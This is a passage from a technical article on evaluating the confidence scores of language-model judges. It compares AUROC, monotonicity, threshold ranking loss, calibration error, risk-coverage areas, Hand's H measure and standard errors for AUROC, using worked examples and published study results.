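Any AUROC below 1 is compatible with people rejecting the most confident verdicts. Suppose people reject 10,000 of 100,000 verdicts. If 100 of the rejected verdicts have the highest confidence scores and the other 9,900 have the lowest, AUROC is 0.99, even though people reject all of the 100 most confident verdicts. When there are many agreed and many rejected verdicts overall, a small group at the top has little effect on AUROC, but a user with a strict confidence threshold keeps only that group.

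Agreement can also rise with confidence when AUROC is poor. Suppose there are two groups of 50 verdicts, with agreement rates of 76% in the higher-confidence group and 74% in the lower. Both kinds of monotonicity hold, but AUROC is only 0.513, and discarding the lower-confidence group raises the agreement rate only from 75% to 76%. Monotonicity concerns only the direction of the change, so it isn't evidence that a threshold is worth using.

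AUROC and monotonicity also rank the two examples in opposite orders. Only the second is monotone, but it is almost useless and has a much lower AUROC than the first.

### Repairing the curve

Gneiting and Vogel cite medical statisticians who hold that direct use of a score with a non-concave curve "must be considered irrational". In the first example, a user who takes the ten most confident verdicts gets 50% agreement, while drawing ten at random from the top 85 would give 94% on average.

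Random choices of this kind can fill in every dent in a ROC curve. The result is the *concave hull*, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the original. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) describes it as the best curve that such mixing can achieve. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm produces the same hull without random draws. Wherever a higher confidence level has a lower agreement rate than the level below it, the algorithm merges the two levels and assigns them their combined agreement rate, and repeats this until no reversals remain.

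Gneiting and Vogel give an example with 12 observations at seven score levels. From the lowest level up, the event rates are 0, 1, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The second level has a higher rate than the third and fourth, so the algorithm merges the three into one level with a rate of 1/3. This raises AUROC from 0.778 to 0.806.

In the example with 100 verdicts, the algorithm merges the top five with the next 80. This raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.875, and agreement now rises with confidence, but only because the score no longer separates the five bad verdicts from the 80 good ones. Merging can't move the five bad verdicts to the bottom, because that would take a new score with some information about what sets them apart.

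The algorithm also removes reversals caused by chance, which nearly always occur in a finite sample. If every verdict has its own confidence value, the agreement rate at each value is either 0% or 100%, so the curve is concave only if every agreed verdict outranks every rejected one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds that the event rate in real data "hardly ever" rises without a break. A dent in a published ROC curve is therefore weak evidence against a score. A repaired curve is equally weak evidence for the score until someone tests the repaired score on new items, because the algorithm makes any score look monotone on the data it was fitted to.

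### What makes agreement rise

Whether the true ROC curve is concave depends on how the scores of agreed and rejected verdicts are distributed. In a common model, each group's scores follow a bell curve. Gneiting and Vogel (2021) point out in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves*, the journal version of their paper, that the ROC curve is then concave only if the two bell curves have the same width. They extend this result to any two distributions with the same shape but different scales.

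The blood sugar example is an exception to this rule because readings vary more among people with diabetes (a standard deviation of 7.2) than among people without it (5.0). In that model, the chance of diabetes is lowest at about 80 mg/dL and rises as readings fall below that. Few people have readings that low, so the reversal has little effect.

For a model judge, agreement could fall as confidence rises at the top of the scale, which is the end users care about. Suppose people agree with 75% of verdicts and the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for agreed verdicts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for rejected ones. AUROC is then 0.71. If a user keeps only the verdicts that score above a threshold, the agreement rate climbs to about 86% as the threshold rises, when 39% of verdicts are kept, and then declines. At a threshold of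 3, the user keeps only 2.3% of verdicts and the rate is back at 75%. Above that, the rate is lower than with no threshold.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) gives a condition under which accuracy always rises with the confidence threshold. It assigns each prediction a signed margin, whose size is the confidence and whose sign is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it's wrong. If these margins follow a bell curve, or certain other symmetric shapes, a stricter threshold raises accuracy when overall accuracy is above 50% and lowers it when overall accuracy is below 50%. The paper leaves open which kinds of distribution make accuracy rise at some thresholds and fall at others.

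If the signed margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds of a correct prediction at confidence t are $e^{2\mu t/\sigma^2}$, which rise with t when μ is positive and fall when it is negative. Agreement can therefore rise with confidence over a whole dataset but fall within one type of item. For example, if a judge matches people on only 45% of items of some type, and the margins there are normally distributed, agreement drops to 38% at a confidence of 2σ. This decline may not appear at all in a curve that pools every type of item.

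### Threshold ranking loss

Li and colleagues measure monotonicity directly, with a quantity that they also call ranking loss. To keep it apart from the pairwise measure, call it *threshold ranking loss*. They set T thresholds at even distances, from the strictest, $\lambda_1$, to the loosest, $\lambda_T$, and calculate the agreement rate $r_i$ among the verdicts that reach each one. The loss is the share of pairs of thresholds in which the stricter one has the lower rate:

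$$L_{\text{threshold}} = \frac{1}{\binom{T}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[r_i < r_j]$$

Threshold ranking loss is 0 for a perfectly monotone score. It compares agreement rates, whereas pairwise ranking loss compares verdicts, and their values can differ widely. In the example with 100 verdicts, pairwise ranking loss is 0.25. If 20 thresholds keep the top 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 verdicts, the stricter threshold has the lower agreement rate in 154 of the 190 pairs of thresholds, so threshold ranking loss is 0.81. For the groups with 76% and 74% agreement, threshold ranking loss is 0.

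Li and colleagues tested judges on picking the best of several answers instead of the better of two. They built sets of 5, 10 and 20 answers from four datasets, with about 3,000 items in each setting, and used Simulated Annotators for the confidence scores. The table shows the range of threshold ranking loss across six judges, calculated with 20 thresholds. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest loss in every column and Mistral-7B the highest.

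| Data | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.11–0.22 | 0.20–0.33 | 0.30–0.44 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.12–0.25 | 0.22–0.36 | 0.33–0.47 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.10–0.20 | 0.18–0.31 | 0.27–0.41 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.11–0.23 | 0.19–0.35 | 0.31–0.46 |

For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the loss rose from 0.14 with five answers to 0.24 with ten and 0.34 with twenty.

Li and colleagues blame dilution, meaning that the judge has to spread its probability over more answers, so each gets less. Dilution must affect some items more than others, because lowering every confidence by the same rule would leave the verdicts in the same order. In their simulation, the uneven effect comes from wrong answers that are nearly as good as the best one. Each wrong answer has a 20% chance of being this good, so an item has on average 0.2 such rivals with two answers and 3.8 with twenty.

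Their remedy is to have the judge first draw up a shortlist, long enough that at least 90% of the time it contains the answer people prefer, and then pick one answer from it. Threshold ranking loss was at most 0.08 for the first stage and 0.07 for the second, across all judges, datasets and numbers of answers.

The three sets of figures measure different things, although together they look like a dramatic improvement. The first stage keeps the original confidence score but changes the target, so that the judge succeeds if the preferred answer is anywhere on the shortlist. The second stage uses another score, based on the gap between the top two answers, and counts only the items whose shortlist contains the preferred answer, though a user can't tell which items those are.

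A sound argument still connects the second stage to the final verdict. The final agreement rate above a threshold is the share of shortlists that contain the preferred answer, times the share of correct picks from those shortlists. If both rise with the threshold, so does their product. Li and colleagues checked the first factor in six settings, using the second-stage score, and found that it rose in all of them. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR with ten answers, the share of shortlists without the preferred answer fell from 8.4% with no threshold to 0.5% at a threshold of 0.8. None of the six settings had twenty answers, where the original problem was worst. Their tables also don't include the final verdict's threshold ranking loss over all items, which would be the fair comparison with the one-stage figures.

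### Problems with counting thresholds

Threshold ranking loss depends on where the thresholds fall, which depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the 85 most confident of the 100 verdicts have scores so close together that the strictest of 20 evenly spaced thresholds keeps only the first five, and the next keeps all 85. The only violations are then the 19 pairs that include the strictest threshold, so the loss drops from 0.81 to 0.10, even though the verdicts are in the same order and the top five agree with humans no more often than before. Pairwise ranking loss and AUROC don't change when only the scale of the scores changes and the order stays the same.

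Strict thresholds may also keep very few verdicts. Li and colleagues space their thresholds over the observed range of confidence. If that includes the top of the range, the strictest threshold keeps only the most confident verdict, or a few that tie with it. If it keeps only one verdict and people reject it, the agreement rate is 0%, and every other threshold with a higher rate adds a violation. One label out of 3,000 can move the loss by 19/190, or 0.10, which is as much as the loss rose for Qwen2.5-72B from five answers to ten. Slightly larger groups are also unreliable. If people agree with 80% of verdicts at every level of confidence, a group of five will have an agreement rate of 60% or less about a quarter of the time.

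This could account for part of the rise with the number of answers. If fewer items get high confidence when there are more answers, the strict thresholds keep fewer verdicts and their agreement rates vary more. Li and colleagues calculated the loss once on each full dataset and give no margin of error, so the size of this effect is hard to know.

The groups also overlap, because every verdict above a strict threshold is above every looser one too. The 190 comparisons are therefore far from independent, and a few unusual verdicts with the highest confidence affect many of them.

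Li and colleagues read a loss of about 0.5 as a sign of random order. A random score does average roughly 0.5 when every threshold keeps many verdicts, but a single result can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With three thresholds that keep one, two and three large groups of equal size, a random score has a 1 in 4 chance of a perfect 0 and a 1 in 4 chance of the worst possible 1. When the groups are small, the average can also shift away from 0.5. If the strictest threshold keeps one verdict from a judge that people agree with 80% of the time, a random score produces a violation there about 20% of the time. If people agree with the judge 35% of the time, the violation rate is about 65%. Judges agree with people less often when there are more answers to choose from, so a random score's expected loss also rises.

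The most serious problem is that the loss does not depend on the size of a violation. If the agreement rate falls from 95.9% to 95.0% in tiny steps as the threshold rises, the loss is 1, although no user would notice the decline. The loss is only 0.10 if the rate rises steadily until the strictest threshold, where it drops to 0%.

Li and colleagues' results show that a high ranking loss can be misleading. Llama-3-8B, choosing among ten summaries on TL;DR, had a loss of 0.32, which seems well on the way to random. But when they set a threshold on the same confidence score, the judge kept 26% of items and agreed with people on 77% of those, compared with 36% overall. Even if the score only separated these two groups, its AUROC would be about 0.73. The score is clearly informative, although agreement may well not rise steadily with confidence.

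### The simulation that links the two

Jin and colleagues treat pairwise ranking loss as "a principled measure of the monotonicity" of a confidence score. They describe the monotonicity assumption as the condition that every verdict humans agree with has higher confidence than every verdict they reject. This condition is much stronger than monotonicity because it requires an AUROC of 1. Agreement rises with confidence across the groups with 76% and 74% agreement, but their AUROC is far below 1.

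Jin and colleagues support the link with a simulation. It gives each item a difficulty, turns this into a probability p that people agree with the verdict, and draws an agreement label with that probability. The confidence score is p plus random noise, cut off at 0 and 1. They then calculate the pairwise ranking loss and a violation rate, which is how often the agreement rate drops between one threshold and the next stricter one. Over 10,000 trials, more noise raised both.

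The result is plausible, but it comes from a model in which agreement always rises with the score. Suppose half the verdicts have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5, and the noise follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1, people agree with 89% of verdicts that score 0.8 and 51% of those that score 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the rates are about 72% and 68%. The extra noise flattens the curve, but agreement still rises with the score at every point. The same holds for any mixture of probabilities with this kind of noise, because a higher score always makes a higher p more likely.

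If Jin and colleagues used such noise, every violation they counted was a chance reversal in a finite sample. Chance reversals are more common when the curve is flat, which is also when ranking loss is high, so violations and ranking loss rise together. With enough items, the violations would disappear at any fixed level of noise, but the ranking loss would stay the same.

A real judge can also make errors that aren't random. For example, it might be most confident when one answer is long and polished but wrong, and people might notice the error. With the same two halves and no noise, AUROC is 0.74. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 (and no cut-off) lowers it to 0.70, but agreement still rises with confidence across the whole range. If there is instead no noise, but a further group making up 2% of all verdicts gets the highest confidence and only 10% agreement, AUROC is again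 0.70. AUROC therefore doesn't distinguish this score from the noisy one, even though a user with the strictest threshold would now get 10% agreement instead of 90%.

Jin and colleagues plot agreement above each confidence threshold for two estimators on real data from Chatbot Arena, with Llama3-8B as the judge. Agreement never fell as the threshold rose for their margin-trained estimator (AUROC 0.72), but it sometimes did for Simulated Annotators (AUROC 0.66). This fits their view that training an estimator to rank verdicts better also reduces such drops, but it is only one comparison, and we can't tell whether a drop is real or due to chance without the number of verdicts behind each point.

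*Nonparametric goodness-of-fit tests for uniform stochastic ordering* proposes formal tests of whether two samples fit the second order in the table above, which for a confidence score is the same as monotonicity. The two samples are the scores of the agreed verdicts and the scores of the rejected verdicts, so the tests need no grid of thresholds. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues use such a test.

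## What do calibration and threshold measures show that ordering does not?

Pairwise ranking loss and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every confidence by ten, or rescaling them all to lie between 0.98 and 0.99, changes neither measure. A user therefore can't tell from an AUROC of 0.80 whether a confidence of 0.9 means 90% agreement, or which threshold would give 90% agreement.

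### Calibration error and the Brier score

With verdicts grouped into bands of similar confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{agreement rate in } b - \text{average confidence in } b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in band b. The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between confidence and agreement label:

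$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose people agree with 90% of the verdicts in one group of 50 and 60% in another group of 50. The table compares three ways of scoring them.

| Confidence for the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.230 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |

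The first two scores order the verdicts identically, but a threshold of 0.90 gives different results. With the first score, humans agree with 90% of the verdicts kept. With the second, all 100 verdicts are kept, and humans agree with only 75% of them.

The third score has the opposite problem, because it is perfectly calibrated but ties every pair. Badshah and colleagues found something close to this when they tested Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than label probability (0.096 against 0.185), but its AUROC was only 0.484.

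The Brier score responds to both calibration and ordering. If $r_b$ is the agreement rate at confidence level $c_b$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(c_b - r_b)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,r_b(1-r_b)$$

The first sum is the penalty for poor calibration. The second gets smaller as the score better separates verdicts that people tend to accept from those they tend to reject. For the overconfident score in the table, the sums are 0.065 and 0.165. For the constant score, they are 0 and 0.188, so its total is better, although it can't help anyone choose which verdicts to keep.

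ECE also has a weakness, because gaps between confidence and agreement cancel within a band when they are in opposite directions. For example, half the verdicts in a band might have a confidence of 0.91 and 100% agreement, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and 90% agreement. The band's average confidence and agreement rate are then both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. If narrower bands separated the two halves, the ECE would be 0.09.

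Radharapu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the *Kuiper statistic*, which uses no bands. It is the distance between the highest and lowest values of a running total of label minus confidence, with the verdicts added in order of confidence. They multiply each difference by the confidence, so that errors at high confidence count most.

### Training a score for calibration

They also trained linear probes directly for calibration, using the Brier score as the loss. Each probe was trained on 4,000 labelled comparisons. Half were labelled with human preferences, and the other half paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The table gives the range of ECE across six judges with between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

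| Test data | Probe | Stated confidence | Majority share of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 0.039–0.093 | 0.120–0.195 | 0.065–0.310 |
| Correct and incorrect answers | 0.018–0.075 | 0.074–0.213 | 0.109–0.261 |
| JudgeBench | 0.048–0.135 | 0.107–0.263 | 0.105–0.259 |
| RewardBench | 0.067–0.190 | 0.007–0.078 | 0.031–0.249 |

The probe did best overall on the first two test sets, which come from the same source as its training data, though the majority share had a slightly lower ECE on human preferences for the two Qwen judges. The probe used about a tenth of the compute of ten runs. It also transferred well to JudgeBench, which it was not trained on. On RewardBench, however, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe for all six judges.

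RewardBench is easier. These six judges and two others averaged 86% accuracy on it, compared with 63% on human preferences. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probe's conservative estimates, which help on hard items but are underconfident on easy ones.

J1-Llama-8B's stated confidence seems to have been well calibrated on RewardBench mostly by luck. The judge's accuracy was 55% on JudgeBench, 61% on human preferences and 84% on RewardBench, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.263, 0.188 and 0.007 respectively. If the judge was overconfident in every confidence band on the first two, its average confidence would then have been about 0.81 and 0.79. On RewardBench it must have been between 0.84 and 0.85. So average confidence barely changed while accuracy rose by almost 30 points, and the two matched only on RewardBench, where the data was easier.

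Calibrating a score better did little for its order. On JudgeBench, the probe halved the ECE of stated confidence for J1-Llama-70B, from 0.155 to 0.074, but raised AUROC only from 0.620 to 0.632. Across seven judges the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. It beat stated confidence by 0.02 or less for five of them, by 0.06 for one, and lost by 0.02 for the other. (JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct, so these figures don't directly measure human agreement.)

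A probe whose confidence scores are too low on new data can still rank the verdicts correctly. A few hundred labels from the new data could be enough to fit an increasing function that corrects the scale without changing AUROC. A score that puts the verdicts in the wrong order is harder to repair.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

Even apart from calibration, two scores with the same AUROC can suit quite different users. Score X, from the earlier example with 100 verdicts, ranks five rejected verdicts first, then the 80 agreed ones, then the other 15 rejected ones, and its AUROC is 0.75. Score Y ranks 40 agreed verdicts first and mixes the other 40 with the 20 rejected ones at random, which also gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

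Score Y correctly orders all 800 pairs that include one of the 40 agreed verdicts at the top and, on average, half of the 800 pairs that include one of the other 40. That makes 1,200 of the 1,600 pairs, so Y also has an AUROC of 0.75.

| Verdicts kept | Agreement with X | Agreement with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 55% | 91% | 91% |
| 85% | 94% | 82% |

Someone who needs 95% agreement can keep 47% of verdicts with Y, but no threshold on X reaches 95%. If 90% is enough, they can keep 88% of verdicts with X but only 57% with Y.

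The ROC curves of X and Y cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, warned that when curves cross, the one with the larger area can be worse over nearly all the thresholds anyone will use. Hand expected crossings to be common, since researchers mostly compare methods that perform about equally well.

### Measures for part of the range

The most direct remedy is to report the *agreement rate at a fixed coverage*. If $K$ is the set of the κn most confident verdicts, it is

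$$A(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa n}\sum_{i \in K} a_i$$

A user who can have people check 60% of items needs only A(0.4). That number may mislead anyone who can have a different share checked, because X and Y swap ranks at 55% coverage. A researcher who picks the coverage after seeing the results could make either score look better.

*Partial AUROC* keeps the area but restricts it to the part of the ROC curve where the user keeps few rejected verdicts. If TPR(u) is the share of agreed verdicts kept when the user keeps a share u of the rejected ones, then

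$$\text{pAUROC}(f) = \frac{1}{f}\int_0^f \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

With f = 0.2, X gets a partial AUROC of 0 and Y gets 0.55. A random order would get 0.1 rather than 0.5, so readers need to know f to interpret the value. Partial AUROC also doesn't compare scores at the same coverage. Keeping a fifth of the rejected verdicts means keeping four verdicts in all with X, but about 52 with Y.

The *area under the precision-recall curve* gives extra weight to the top of the list. Precision is the agreement rate among the verdicts kept, and recall is the share of all agreed verdicts that the user keeps. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each agreed verdict:

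$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,a_i=1} \big(\text{agreement rate among verdicts with confidence} \ge c_i\big)$$

X gets 0.83 and Y gets 0.94, but a random order would get roughly 0.80, the overall agreement rate. In Badshah and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, stated confidence had a precision-recall area of 0.761, which is only slightly better than a random order would get, since people agreed with 75.5% of the verdicts.

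Because precision-recall area depends on the agreement rate, it can also rank two methods differently from AUROC. With Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench, label probability ordered its verdicts better than Swap-and-Aggregate did (AUROC 0.727 against 0.673) but had a smaller precision-recall area (0.891 against 0.897). Swap-and-Aggregate's area gained from its more accurate verdicts (81% against 76%).

The area also depends on which label counts as positive. A user looking for rejected verdicts starts from the lowest confidence and counts rejections as positives. X then gets 0.80 and Y gets 0.37, the reverse of the result above.

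*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not in general a better measure than AUROC when one label is much rarer than the other, though many researchers prefer it in that case. It can also give too much weight to improvements in groups where positive labels are more common. For a model used as a judge, those groups would be the types of item on which people already tend to agree with it.

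### Averaging over every coverage

Work on selective classification usually plots error against coverage. The *selective risk* is the error rate among the verdicts kept, which is 1 minus their agreement rate. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines risk for any loss, not only yes-or-no error, so with a panel of annotators the loss for each verdict could be the share of people who reject it.

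The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. If $e_k$ is the number of rejected verdicts among the k most confident,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{k}$$

Lower values are better. Y gets 0.079 and X gets 0.208, which is slightly worse than the 0.20 expected from a random order. X does this badly even though it lets a user keep 85 verdicts with only five errors.

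AURC gives the most weight to rejected verdicts at the top of the ranking because each term of the sum is divided by k, the number of verdicts kept. A rejected verdict in first place counts in every term, and it is the only verdict kept in the first term and half of those kept in the second. Among 100 verdicts, it adds 0.052 to AURC, about seven times as much as a rejected verdict in 50th place.

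Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this weighting and propose dividing by n instead. The result is the *area under the generalised risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC):

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{n} \approx (1-\text{AUROC})\,m(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^2$$

Here m is the judge's overall agreement rate. Each term is now the share of all verdicts that the user keeps but people reject. The top verdict counts only about twice as much as the 50th.

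Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, AURC ranked one score above another that had higher accuracy and better ordering. A few confident errors caused this, most of them on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Such errors could distort AURC just as much for model judges, since a confident "error" may be an item that one annotator mislabelled by accident.

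AUGRC is useful for comparing estimators that change the judge's verdicts as well as its confidence. In the RewardBench example, its formula gives 0.070 for Swap-and-Aggregate and 0.080 for label probability, so the more accurate verdicts outweigh the worse ordering. But AUGRC depends only on the agreement rate and AUROC, so two scores that rank the same verdicts with the same AUROC also have the same AUGRC, as X and Y do at 0.06. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to part of the coverage range when some levels of coverage don't matter.

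AURC differs greatly between X and Y because it puts so much weight on the top few verdicts. AUGRC, which removes that weight, shows no difference. Neither measure takes into account how many verdicts the user intends to keep.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand raised a deeper objection to AUROC than the problem of crossing ROC curves. Let c be the loss from keeping a verdict that people would reject, and 1 − c the loss from setting aside one they would accept. If a verdict has a calibrated confidence of q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from keeping it and (1 − c)q from setting it aside. Keeping it gives the smaller expected loss when q is above c, so the best threshold is c.

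Since different users have different costs, a summary of performance has to average over c in some way. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to averaging the lowest achievable cost, weighting each value of c by how often the score takes the corresponding value, so the weights depend on the score being tested.

Suppose people agree with 75% of a judge's verdicts. If a calibrated estimator puts nearly all of them close to 0.75, AUROC gives most weight to users for whom wrongly keeping a verdict does three times as much harm as wrongly discarding one. If another puts half of them near 0.9 and half near 0.6, AUROC gives most weight to users for whom that ratio is near 9 or 1.5. But the harm done by a bad verdict doesn't depend on which estimator someone uses. Hand compares this weighting to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

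Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, uses the same weights w(c) for every score:

$$L = \int_0^1 \min_\lambda \big[c\,\pi_0 K_0(\lambda) + (1-c)\,\pi_1(1-K_1(\lambda))\big]\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\text{ref}}}$$

The shares of rejected and agreed verdicts are $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the shares of each that a threshold λ keeps are $K_0$ and $K_1$, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss for a useless score. Hand first suggested a Beta(2, 2) distribution for w, which treats the two errors symmetrically. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) replaced it with Beta(1 + π₁, 1 + π₀), which peaks at c = π₁ and so gives more weight to mistakes on the rarer label. For a judge with 80% agreement, the peak is where keeping a rejected verdict counts four times as much as discarding an agreed one.

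With these weights, X has an H measure of 0.70 and Y has 0.19. The H measure assumes that each user picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss, and for X that is nearly always the one that keeps 85 verdicts. X's poor performance at stricter thresholds doesn't lower its score, because no sensible user would choose them. AURC averages over every threshold, and by that measure X was worse than random.

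Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that it is too optimistic to assume the best threshold will be used, since the threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on new data. They draw the threshold at random from the scores of the test items, independently of the costs, and treat all values of c as equally likely. The expected loss is then a linear function of AUROC, with the same cost weights for every confidence score. They also consider Hand's beta distribution at least as arbitrary as a uniform one.

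*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) matches measures to the ways people set thresholds. In its example, classifier A has the better AUROC (0.791 against 0.671) and classifier B has the better Brier score (0.231 against 0.328). A orders the items well, but its scores are poor probabilities. B therefore has the lower expected loss (0.231 against 0.328) when users read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold equal to c, while A has the lower expected loss (0.188 against 0.248) when they use c to set the share of items on each side of the threshold.

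In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021), Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the derivation but question its assumption that the threshold is drawn from the test items. This makes every rank equally likely to be the cutoff, so a user is as likely to keep 1% of verdicts as 99%. They call this "a very strong assumption", and one that people make without realising it. They still accept AUROC as a coherent measure of how well a score separates two groups.

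If every coverage is equally likely, the user of a model judge keeps an average share of π₁/2 + π₀ × AUROC of the agreed verdicts. This formula is equivalent to one that Hand gives for screening. The average is 0.55 for both X and Y, compared with 0.50 for a random order and 0.60 for a perfect one. It doesn't apply to a user who has already decided to keep 40% or 85% of verdicts.

### Choosing a measure

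Someone who plans to set a threshold of 0.9 without testing it needs to know how often humans agree with verdicts whose confidence is near 0.9, on data like their own. ECE is only a rough guide to this because it averages over the whole confidence scale. The other practical questions depend on the order of the verdicts, and they have different answers for the same two scores.

| Question | Measure | X | Y |
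|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the score separate agreed from rejected verdicts overall? | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| People can check 60% of items. How good are the rest? | Agreement at 40% coverage | 87.5% | 100% |
| People can check 15% of items. How good are the rest? | Agreement at 85% coverage | 94% | 82% |
| How many verdicts can I keep at 95% agreement? | Coverage at 95% agreement | None | 47% |
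| How many can I keep at 90% agreement? | Coverage at 90% agreement | 88% | 57% |
| Which score finds rejected verdicts best, starting from the least confident? | Precision-recall area, rejections as positives | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Which judge and score together let the fewest errors through, if any coverage is possible? | AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Which score costs least if I can find the best threshold but don't yet know my costs? | H measure | 0.70 | 0.19 |

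## When can two ranking losses or AUROC values be compared?

Two AUROC values can differ by chance, because another sample of items would give different values. They can also differ because of the judges, the verdicts or the items, even if the confidence estimators are equally good. The same is true of ranking loss, which is 1 minus AUROC when there are no ties.

### How large is the chance error?

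Suppose people agree with 375 of a judge's 500 verdicts and reject 125, and AUROC is 0.70. There are 46,875 pairs of one accepted and one rejected verdict. The *standard error* measures how much a value typically varies from sample to sample. If the pairs were independent, it would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 46,875), or 0.002, but the actual standard error is about 0.025.

The pairs aren't independent because they share verdicts. Each rejected verdict is in 375 pairs, so if just one moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, all 375 would reverse and AUROC would fall by 0.008. Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for this:

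$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here θ is the AUROC. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random agreed verdicts both outrank a random rejected one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random agreed verdict outranks two random rejected ones. If two comparisons that share a verdict were independent, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ would both equal θ² and only the first term would remain. Hanley and McNeil suggest $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$ for planning a study. These formulas are exact for exponentially distributed scores.

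In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.75. An estimate from about 340 independent pairs would be equally precise. The approximation depends on which verdicts are treated as the positives, and using the rejected ones gives a standard error of 0.029 instead.

The smaller group, here the rejected verdicts, limits the precision, so a judge that matches people more often needs a larger test set to reach the same standard error. With 125 rejected verdicts, the standard error would stay near 0.020 even if the number of agreed verdicts grew without limit. If the judge matched people on 95% of the 500 items, only 25 verdicts would be rejected and the standard error would be 0.046.

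AUROC is undefined for a judge that makes no errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares five GPT models on the same 108 forced-choice trials, and GPT-5.5 got every one right. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873). With so few trials, this gap could easily be due to chance. A model with 11 errors and an AUROC of 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.06.

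Small differences take many labels to detect. According to Hanley and McNeil's table, detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 with 80% probability requires 652 positives and 652 negatives for each score, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. For 0.70 against 0.72, their formula gives about 4,100 of each. These numbers assume that each score is tested on a separate set of items. Researchers usually test scores on the same items, which makes differences easier to detect.

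### Comparing two scores on the same items

Two confidence scores tested on the same items often misrank the same ones, so part of the chance error cancels when we subtract one AUROC from the other. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.025. The standard error of their difference is 0.035 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.008 if the correlation is 0.95. A difference of 0.03 is less than one standard error in the first case and almost four in the second.

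DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced a test that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. It computes the share of rejected verdicts ranked below each agreed verdict, and the share of agreed verdicts ranked above each rejected verdict, counting ties as half. The table shows these shares for the earlier example of eight verdicts, using both the original confidences and the coarse "high" or "low" version.

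| Confidence | Agreement label | Share in right order, original | Share in right order, "high" or "low" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

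The five differences for agreed verdicts average 0.10, and so do the three for rejected ones. This is the difference between the two AUROCs, 0.733 and 0.633. Its standard error is

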